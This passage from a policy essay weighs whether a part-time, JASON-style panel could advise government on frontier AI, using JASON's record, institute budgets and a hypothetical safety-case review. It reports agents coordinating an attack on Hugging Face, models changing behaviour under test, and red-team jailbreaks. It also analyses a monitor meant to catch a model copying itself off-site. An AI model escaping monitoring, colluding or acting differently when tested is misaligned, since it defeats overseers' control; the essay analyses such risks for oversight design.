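Before the groups sued, a Pentagon spokesperson told NPR that MITRE was responsible for the analysis and recommendations and had safeguards against conflicts of interest. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) noted that both men's companies could benefit from the study's conclusions about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would not say whether the two were special government employees or contractors. This matters because the criminal conflict-of-interest law would apply to them as employees but probably not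 as contractors.

In Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), POGO's Scott Amey says the Pentagon is trying to present the project as "some kind of contractor-like service", but that Hegseth's memo describes something else. The published facts mostly support him. Hegseth created the project, chose its leaders and put one of his own officials in charge, whereas JASON existed long before its present contract and chooses its own members. If the court accepts that MITRE's role exempts the project from FACA, officials could avoid the law by picking their own advisers and having a contractor run the meetings.

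The complaint about openness is probably stronger than the one about balance, because courts have often been reluctant to decide which opinions a committee needs. The Pentagon has also weakened its own position. When it announced the Homeland Defense Board on 11 September, it argued that contracted studies were not enough because they lacked "independent, and external peer review", but 19 days later it commissioned Project Meridian through a contractor.

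The groups may win too late to affect the study. The government normally has 60 days to answer a lawsuit, which would take this one into January, and the project's findings are due on 28 January 2027. Only an early court order would be likely to stop the study before then.

### What JASON got right and wrong about AI

JASON has published at least two studies of AI. The first was for the Pentagon's research office, which asked JASON to explain recent advances to technically educated readers. The office also asked how those advances related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could do any intellectual task a person can, and what basic research the Pentagon should support.

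JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) rightly treated deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, as a turning point. Its most durable warning was that these networks fail in ways people do not understand, and that engineers had no established methods for checking them. The scientists thought this might limit military use, especially in lethal weapons. Developers still cannot fully explain or predict what their models do.

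The study was less consistent about self-driving vehicles. Its summary said that deep learning had made them practical and that policy now limited them more than technology did. A later chapter, which was closer to the truth, said that their performance was only just becoming acceptable in easy conditions and that military versions would take at least a decade of hard work.

Its worst judgment was about AGI. The Jasons saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI" and thought that advances in deep learning might affect it "only modestly". They advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research "modest". Companies have since used deep learning to build general-purpose models that can write software, hold conversations and do original mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), for example, describes how the company's researchers used one of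 these models to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms.

The Jasons also wrote that most computer scientists considered talk of "existential threats" from AI "at best uninformed". That may have been the common view at the time, but it did not last. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Experts still disagree about the danger.

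Part of this was bad luck, because the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in June 2017, five months after the report. The report's short section on "attention", one of the transformer's main components, is about finding the interesting parts of an image.

The scientists' sources were probably also a problem. All their briefings were unclassified, and most came from academics, although companies were already doing much of the leading work. Their security clearances did not help them learn what companies had not disclosed. When they discussed Google's new AI chip, for example, they could say little except that Google claimed it used a tenth as much energy as an unnamed alternative.

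Some of JASON's recommendations were sensible whatever happened to AGI. It advised the Pentagon to keep a group of knowledgeable people to follow the field, to turn AI into an engineering discipline, and to give researchers labeled data and access to large computing clusters. An agency that followed the first recommendation would have had a good chance of noticing when the AGI forecast began to fail.

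The second study, *Artificial Intelligence for Health and Health Care*, came out in December 2017. Two federal health offices requested it, with support from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, and asked what AI could realistically do within ten years. One of those offices, ONC, says in *Hype to Reality* that JASON found the advances real but dependent on access to good health data. JASON recommended collecting data from smartphones and data on patients' surroundings and habits.

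This study has aged better. The Jasons noted that neural networks could already match good doctors at some narrow diagnostic tasks, such as recognizing skin cancer. By 2025 the Food and Drug Administration had authorized more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. Aftergood (2018), in *JASON*, quotes the Jasons' warning that dubious health apps and websites were already appearing. The Jasons also imagined people using a phone to check themselves every week for signs of cancer or heart disease, but this has not become routine.

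The health study's question was easier because it concerned particular uses over a fixed period, and researchers had already tested some of those uses. The Pentagon wanted to know how a whole field would develop, which is much harder to work out from published results.

### The cryptographers' panel

In November 2026 a panel of cryptographers took on a narrower AI question and answered it much faster. Anthropic had reported in July that its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. On 30 November the company published four papers with new results on lattice cryptography, the family of methods behind the main US standards for protecting data from quantum computers. One of the papers described a new quantum attack.

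The Cryptography Incident Review Group released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that same month. The group concluded that the attack did not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. But it expected the attack to improve, and advised organizations to keep moving to encryption that resists quantum computers.

Anthropic published on the last day of November, so the panel must have seen the results in advance or, much less likely, finished within hours. It was judging the mathematics rather than the model that produced it. A computer had checked the proofs, so the cryptographers could concentrate on what the results meant for systems in use. On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency responsible for the standards, said it had also assessed the results and still had confidence in the standards.

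## Could a part-time body supply expertise on frontier AI?

The cryptographers' panel could work from checked proofs and public standards, but most questions about frontier AI involve unreleased models, company secrets and evidence that experts interpret differently.

The government would not need a new law to put such questions to part-time advisers. When Congress ordered the Pentagon in 2019 to keep using JASON, the subjects it listed included "existential and technologically-amplified threats to national security", as the Federation of American Scientists reported. It is unclear whether JASON, or a new group like it, could do the work well.

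### The case for a part-time body

A part-time body could reach people who will not take a government job. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, puts the top salary for nearly all federal technical jobs at $195,200, though a few senior posts pay up to $250,600. The median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000, and Meta has reportedly offered packages as high as $1.5 billion.

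An engineer earning $500,000 who moved to the best-paid ordinary federal job would give up about $305,000 a year. If the same engineer took 30 days of unpaid leave to work at JASON's 2019 rate of $1,200 a day, they would lose about $26,500. The pay gap is therefore a much bigger obstacle to hiring AI experts full-time than to using them as part-time advisers.

Low cost is a weaker argument for a part-time body on AI. JASON's contract has cost about $9.2 million a year, which is tiny by the Pentagon's standards but close to the whole $10 million that Congress gives the American center for testing frontier models. A single study would be small next to that center's budget. If JASON does ten studies a year, each costs a little under $1 million.

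One body could also serve several agencies. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that knowledge of Claude Mythos, a model with a striking ability to hack, spread unevenly through the government. Weeks after the model's release, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to it. A shared group of advisers could have explained the model to every department, if the group had access itself.

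Recent events have strengthened the argument for independence. The American center, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for publication to resume, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the staff to report to it informally.

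If a group chose its own members and leaders, officials could not remove its head, but they could still cancel its contract or withhold its reports, as JASON's sponsors have done.

### What people have proposed

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for an AI version of JASON. The closest proposal is Mahmood's "Tech Force Reserve", whose members would be special government employees who keep their jobs in industry. Mahmood suggests that the Pentagon try it first, with $100 million from Congress for pay and security clearances. The reserve would probably bring in skilled people, but each would work for the agency that hired them. It would not give the government a group that could choose its own members or turn down a badly framed question.

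Other proposals rely on permanent staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* recommends a federally funded research center for the Commerce Department, with the same legal form as the centers MITRE runs. The Federation's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends enlarging CAISI and giving it its own secure computers. The Institute for Progress wants to raise CAISI's budget to $84 million and spend about a tenth of its staff and overhead budget on contracts and grants for outside expertise, or roughly $7 million, which is somewhat less than JASON costs.

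*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that if a single national project is set up to build artificial general intelligence, its board should be modeled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants. By law, the nuclear board's members must be respected experts in nuclear safety.

Most of these proposals treat part-time experts as a supplement. Meanwhile, President Trump has asked his part-time science council to report on the risks of AI.

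### Physics then and AI now

JASON's founders could find most of the people they wanted in a few university departments. They already knew one another, and Palladium argues that formalizing these ties was the key to JASON. Leading AI researchers, by contrast, are spread across universities, startups and large companies, and the companies compete fiercely.

A related problem came up long ago in fields where the government employed almost all the experts. *Political Problems Facing Governments in Using Scientific Advice* (2008) recommended that academies and scientific societies assemble independent scientists who knew enough to criticize the official ones. Universities could do the same for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) had more than twenty contributors from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. But writing a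 policy report requires less inside knowledge than judging an unreleased model.

Former company employees can supply some of the missing expertise. Paul Christiano led work on aligning models at OpenAI and is now head of AI safety at the American center. Such people know how a developer works and which internal documents to ask for. However, their knowledge goes out of date, and many still own shares in their former employers.

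#### Shares in the companies

The early Jasons had a stake in military funding, which supported their universities and sometimes their students, but few could have become rich because of a JASON report. AI researchers often hold shares or options in the companies they would be assessing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) points out that selling such holdings makes little sense for a short government appointment, and that restrictions on later work could outlast the appointment by years.

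Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's AI Security Institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the company's value at about $4 billion in early 2023 and says it could soon reach $900 billion. Each share would have risen less than 225-fold, because the company has issued many new ones. Even so, very few people would give up gains of that size for six weeks' work.

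The usual remedy of having advisers withdraw from studies of their own company is not enough in an industry with so few rivals, because an Anthropic shareholder could gain from a damaging report on OpenAI. Under a stricter rule, anyone with a stake in any frontier developer could testify but not sit on the panel. The summer studies of the 1950s already separated participants from the specialists they questioned. The drawback is that some of the best-informed people would have no vote on the conclusions.

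#### Who holds the secrets

A security clearance gave Jasons access to much of what they needed because the government owned the weapons and the data, but it can't give advisers access to a model that belongs to a company. The Institute for Progress notes that competition leads companies to keep secret much of what they know about frontier AI.

Even a large government institute depends on AI developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Developers also do not tell its researchers how they train their top models.

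A company has a reason to open its files voluntarily when it wants a favorable judgment that others will believe, and a small panel that signs a confidentiality agreement may worry it less than a permanent inspector. But the company then has some of the power that a sponsor has over JASON, because it can narrow the question, delay the data and object to publication. Either the sponsor or the company could therefore obstruct an AI study.

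Clearances would still be useful for part of the work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the American center to lead unclassified evaluations, but whether a model's advice would help someone build a particular weapon may depend on secret facts about the weapon, which cleared advisers could check.

#### How quickly a study goes out of date

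JASON takes about six months to get from an agreed question to a finished report, and a frontier model can lose its lead in that time. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, whose weights anyone can download, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A report recommending that a developer restrict access to hacking abilities could arrive just as they became freely available.

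Some questions change more slowly. JASON's 2017 warning about checking neural networks is still useful, unlike its forecast about general AI. An adviser can spend a summer studying whether a test measures what its designers think it does, because developers may use the same kind of test on several generations of models. A part-time group could also keep a few members on call outside the summer, as long as their employers agreed to release them at short notice.

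### Which tasks suit part-timers

| Task | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a safety argument | Part-timers, with staff to run tests | It needs several disciplines and has a clear end |
| Judging a disputed technical claim | Part-timers | One fatal flaw may settle the matter |
| Setting a research agenda | Part-timers | Priorities change over years, and breadth helps |
| Investigating an accident | Staff, with part-timers on call | Evidence disappears quickly |
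| Testing each new model | Staff | The work never stops and results are due in days |
| Inspecting a developer | Staff | Inspectors have to return, sometimes without notice |
| Enforcing rules | Staff with legal powers | Officials must answer for the decision |

Testing is the work that most clearly needs full-time staff. The British institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its parent department, DSIT. It released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Its red team, which looks for ways around a model's safeguards, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT. When the team finds a weakness, it tells the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back, so someone must be available to test the model again.

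Much of this work is also laborious. A model's score can depend heavily on the software and instructions around it, so testers have to try many setups. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to find out whether it failed because of its own limits or a bad test question. A professor who visits for six weeks could improve the method but could not apply it to every model for the rest of the year.

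Accidents are harder to classify. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). That August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, published an investigation. A mixed group of scientists is well suited to explaining such an event, but investigators first have to secure the computer records.

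### What government needs in-house

Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than its American counterpart. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees at the British institute in May 2026, while the institute itself claims more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. Transformer says the institute has more than three times the American center's staff, which would put the center at a few dozen people.

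The Associated Press calculates that the American center's $10 million is about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer includes money from a government loan, which brings the American total to $15 million, and puts the British budget at almost six times that. Both estimates imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year.

Salaries do not explain the difference in staff. Britain's AI Security Institute makes most of its offers between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its August 2026 job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The top figure is about $195,000, almost exactly the usual American limit. Many of the institute's employees nevertheless turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

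The British institute can offer early access to frontier models, freedom to publish some research, and close contact with the prime minister's office. The American center has lost two heads in a year. NIST, its parent agency, announced testing agreements with three developers in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, but in May the Commerce Department removed details of them from its website without explanation. Washington might attract more full-time experts by offering stable, influential jobs, even at the present pay. The US Tech Force, a program of one- and two-year technical jobs in federal agencies, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, though nobody knows how many came from people who understand frontier models.

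JASON's members together do about as much work as five to eight full-time employees, so a similar AI body could not replace even the small American center. It would also depend on such a center to frame its questions. According to *Keith Brueckner (1924-2014). A biographical memoir* (2023), JASON's founders hoped to avoid this problem by having agencies present broad concerns from which the scientists would form their own questions, but this independence later caused friction with sponsors. Forming their own questions would be even harder for outside scientists advising on AI, because they may not know which unreleased models exist.

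The government therefore needs some staff who follow the field every day and can recognize when an outside study would help, negotiate access to the model, and challenge its findings. It also needs engineers who can repeat a panel's tests on the model's next version. The Institute for Progress estimates that a minimal center would cost $26 million a year, with each technical employee costing about $350,000 including overhead. A government without such people would struggle even to choose good advisers. The Institute for Law & AI found that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to assess specialists quickly.

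Good staff still need a way to reach the people who decide. In 2026 the administration restricted the export of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The American center seems to have tested one of them only days earlier, but Transformer reports that the test results had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. A part-time panel reporting to the same center would have had the same problem. The committee that Eisenhower turned into PSAC after Sputnik had able members from the start, but it had little effect until the president wanted its advice.

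### A six-week study of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to let a new model write and run code inside the company with little supervision. The developer argues in its safety case that if the model tried to copy itself to an outside computer, a monitoring program would detect the attempt and staff would stop it in time.

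CAISSI sponsors the study, and a nonprofit host holds the contract and arranges secure rooms. The terms of reference require the panel to answer only whether the evidence supports the claim about monitoring. They also allow it to look at other ways to prevent the same harm, so that it does not repeat the mistake of the nuclear aircraft study. The panel does not advise on whether the developer should use the model.

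#### Members and recusals

The panel has twelve members. Four are machine-learning researchers who have tested models or tried to defeat monitoring systems, two are computer security engineers, two are statisticians, and two have reviewed safety cases for nuclear plants or aircraft. One is an accident investigator, and the chair is an experienced generalist. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns against treating machine-learning publications as a qualification to assess frontier risks, which is a good reason to include people from other fields.

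A standing group chooses the panel's members, as JASON does, so that neither CAISI nor the developer can add a sympathetic member. Panel members may not hold shares, options or a paid position in any frontier developer, and they agree not to discuss jobs with one during the study. The group publishes their names and past employers with the report so that the public can judge their independence. Developers' employees and shareholders may testify.

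If everyone works five days a week, the study takes 360 person-days. That is about twice the work of an average JASON study, or between a fifth and a third of JASON's total work in a year. At JASON's overall cost per day, the study would cost between $1.7 million and $2.8 million, not including computing.

#### Access

The developer signs an access agreement before the panel meets. The developer provides the exact version of the model that the safety case covers, along with the monitoring program, complete test records, and reports of earlier failures. Members can interview the developer's engineers without managers present, but members never take a copy of the model away. Four CAISSI engineers run the panel's experiments on the developer's computers so that members don't spend much of their time learning to use those computers.

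This is more access than the British institute normally gets, at least to information about training. The panel needs some of that information because a model might have learned to behave well only under test conditions. The institute is already studying whether models recognize tests and change their behavior. The report has to list any document the developer refuses to provide.

#### What the panel would check

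In the first week the members break the safety case into separate claims and decide which matter most. They spend the next three weeks testing them. Suppose the developer has planted 300 escape attempts and the monitor has caught every one. If *n* independent trials produce no misses, a standard rule gives 95 percent confidence that the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 1 percent here.

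The risk from a 1 percent miss rate depends on how often the model tries to get past the monitor. If it made 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. To show that the miss rate is below one in a thousand, the developer would need about 3,000 trials without a miss. Even then, the result would hold only if the planted attempts resembled what the model would really do. The security engineers therefore try to invent attempts that the developer did not think of.

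The panel also measures how long staff take to respond. If copying the model takes twenty minutes and the night shift needs thirty to react, the claim fails however good the monitor is. This resembles JASON's work on the army's electric gun, where one impossible requirement was enough to rule it out. Finding such a flaw is much easier than proving that none exists, so the panel should word a favorable report more cautiously than an unfavorable one.

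Members criticize one another's drafts in the fifth week, and the developer checks the facts but not the conclusions. The members finish in the sixth week. If they discover an immediate danger, they tell CAISSI and the developer the same day.

#### The report and the public summary

The full report goes to CAISSI and the developer. It states whether the evidence supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it, and includes any dissent. The report applies only to the version the panel examined, and it lists the changes that would make it out of date, such as further training, new tools for the model or a different monitor. CAISSI's staff have to watch for those changes after the panel finishes its work.

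The contract requires a public summary within 30 days. The developer and CAISSI may ask to remove details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, but not the conclusions. A reviewer outside both organizations settles disputes, and the published text marks where details were removed. These terms would make it harder to black out a whole summary, as the NNSA did with JASON's plutonium study. Members may also publicly correct anyone who misrepresents their findings, a right that Richard Blankenbecler asked JASON's host for around 1970.

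The biggest weakness of this design is that it needs the developer's consent. Companies would probably volunteer only the safety cases they expected to pass. As a customer, the government could partly get around this by requiring such a review before an agency puts a model on its secret networks. Extending this rule to models the government does not buy would probably require a law.
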